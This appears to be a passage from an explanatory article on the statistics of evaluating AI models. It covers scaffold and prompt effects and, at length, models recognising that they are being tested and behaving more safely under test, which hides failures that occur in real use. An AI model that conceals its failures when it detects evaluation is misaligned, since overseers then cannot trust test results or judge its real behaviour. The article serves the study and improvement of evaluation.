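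Estimating how much conditions vary takes more than two dates. For the earlier suite of 100 questions, with a within-question variance of 0.06 and ten runs of each question per day, random variation between runs gives each day's score a standard error of 0.8 points. If the daily scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance between days is about 3² − 0.8² = 8.4, which is a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Extra runs on one day don't reduce this day-to-day variation, but averaging the scores from five days cuts the total standard error to 3/√5, or 1.3 points.

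For an open-weight model, the evaluator can also compare a provider's answers with those from a local copy whose settings are known. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the provider's answer to each prompt among the local copy's answers. If the provider's and the local copy's answers come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely.

### Prompts and scaffolds

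Even with a stable server, the score depends on how the evaluator asks the question. The job-search company Indeed tested five models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice suite. It ran each question five times with an instruction to reason step by step and five times with an instruction to answer directly. The table shows how many points step-by-step reasoning added.

| Model and subject | Change in score | 95% interval |
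|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | +42.3 | 39.3 to 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, biology | −17.4 | −19.9 to −14.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, mathematics | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 |

Gemma's change is about 28 times its standard error. Llama's loss may be largely due to formatting, because the grader couldn't find an answer in 31% of its step-by-step responses, compared with 2% of its direct ones. The newest model hardly changed, so older results may overstate how sensitive current models are to this instruction. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, rewording a harmful request changed some failure rates by several orders of magnitude.

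The scaffold can matter just as much for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. With ten suite runs for each, the standard error of that gap is about 0.6 points. Devstral-2 solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent (63.5% against 31.4%), but only about as many with R2E-Gym (34.9% against 34.4%). DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it with R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there.

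More runs with either scaffold would not show which comparison to believe. Kaur argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate describes a model together with the testing procedure, and the same applies to a success rate. A company choosing a coding agent should test the scaffold it plans to use. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with an attack needs its performance with the best scaffold an attacker could build. Averaging over scaffolds would understate the danger, and even the highest score found so far is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

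### How often models recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes whether a model recognises an evaluation, whether it says so, and whether it acts on it. Researchers measure these three separately.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models recognise tests. The researchers showed 12 models a total of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination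 gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-model developer did best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but newer models have since replaced it and may do better.

An AUROC of 0.89 means that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 89% of the time, not that it recognises 89% of tests. The models were also asked directly, and might not have considered whether a transcript was a test without being prompted. Some of their success may also come from irrelevant clues, such as which model wrote the replies. This explained 11% of the variance in scores, and every model rated transcripts of real use as more authentic when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies.

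Estimates of how often models mention being tested vary widely, so a rate from one suite is weak evidence of the rate in another. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. But such remarks were extremely rare in the environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which give models opportunities to cheat.

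A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, a classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The activations therefore contain this information, but the models may not use it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

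The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they mention a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention one. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. This is only a correlation, and the prompts that look most like tests may also be the easiest to refuse.

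Experiments that intervene directly are stronger evidence. The same paper describes how Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, which changed how often the model acted covertly. Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal activations associated with recognising tests, which changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Recognising a test can therefore affect behaviour, but these results don't establish a general correction factor.

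*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### A failure rate that converges to the wrong value

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests in use, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. If it behaves normally on the other 10%, the measured failure rate tends to

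0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%

After 10,000 runs, a typical result is 20 failures, with an exact 95% interval of 0.12% to 0.31%. After a million runs, the interval is about 0.19% to 0.21%. The runs are independent, and two halves of the data will differ only by chance. The rate in use is ten times higher, but neither the intervals nor a comparison of the two halves can show this.

The scores can't reveal it, because they depend only on the product of two unknowns: the share of tests the model fails to recognise and its failure rate in use. Many combinations fit the same data:

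| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in use that gives a measured rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 99% | 20% |

Discarding runs in which the model mentions being tested helps only a little. If the model recognises 90 of every 100 runs as tests and mentions it in half of those, this removes 45 runs. The model also recognised 45 of the remaining 55 as tests, so the measured rate rises only to 10/55 × 2%, or 0.36%.

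The problem is worse if the model recognises the whole suite and behaves well throughout. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe, with no failures, or unsafe, with a 2% failure rate in use. The evaluator also gives an unsafe model a 30% chance of recognising the suite and hiding its failures. A safe model always passes, while an unsafe one passes all n runs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98ⁿ. After 200 runs without a failure, the probability that the model is unsafe has fallen from 50% to 24%. After a million, it is still 23%. Without the possibility of hiding, 200 runs would have reduced it to 1.7%.

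The runs add so little because they share a cause. Once the model's behaviour in tests is fixed, each run is an independent draw from that behaviour, so there is no autocorrelation to detect. But all the draws are evidence about test behaviour, and the link between test behaviour and behaviour in use is a single unknown that no run measures. Kaur makes the same point using information theory. If one policy for tests determines every result, all the results together can't give more information about safety than the policy itself does. The upper limits from clean results still hold, but only for failures in tests.

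### Comparing the test with use

Sampling statistics were never meant to show whether a test samples the behaviour that matters. A standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the value that the sampling procedure converges to, whatever that value is. Kaur lists a large enough sample and a representative one as separate requirements, and Indeed states at the outset that its intervals assume questions drawn at random from the target distribution. To check whether the test captures the right behaviour, the evaluator also needs a comparison in which the test itself varies.

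The most direct comparison is with real use. In the 2% example, 1,000 conversations sampled at random from a deployed service would contain about 20 failures, while 1,000 test runs would contain about two. That difference is almost four standard errors, so a modest sample from real use can expose an error that a million test runs would miss. The evaluator needs to use the same grader and a similar mix of requests for both samples, or the gap could have another explanation. This comparison comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and rare failures require far larger samples.

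Before releasing a model, evaluators can test it on real conversations with earlier models by removing the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remained detectable even after they replaced the last nine messages, so a new model might detect that it didn't write the earlier replies. Evaluators can check for this by measuring how test-like the conversations look to the new model.

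Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, then run the same suite again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. Adjusting its activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew the right answer in advance, so the experiment checks the method, just as tokens with known rates check a method for estimating rare failures. With an ordinary model, a rise in failures after the adjustment would suggest that recognition had been hiding them, provided that random adjustments of the same size had no such effect. An unchanged failure rate would be inconclusive, because the adjustment might not have removed the recognition.
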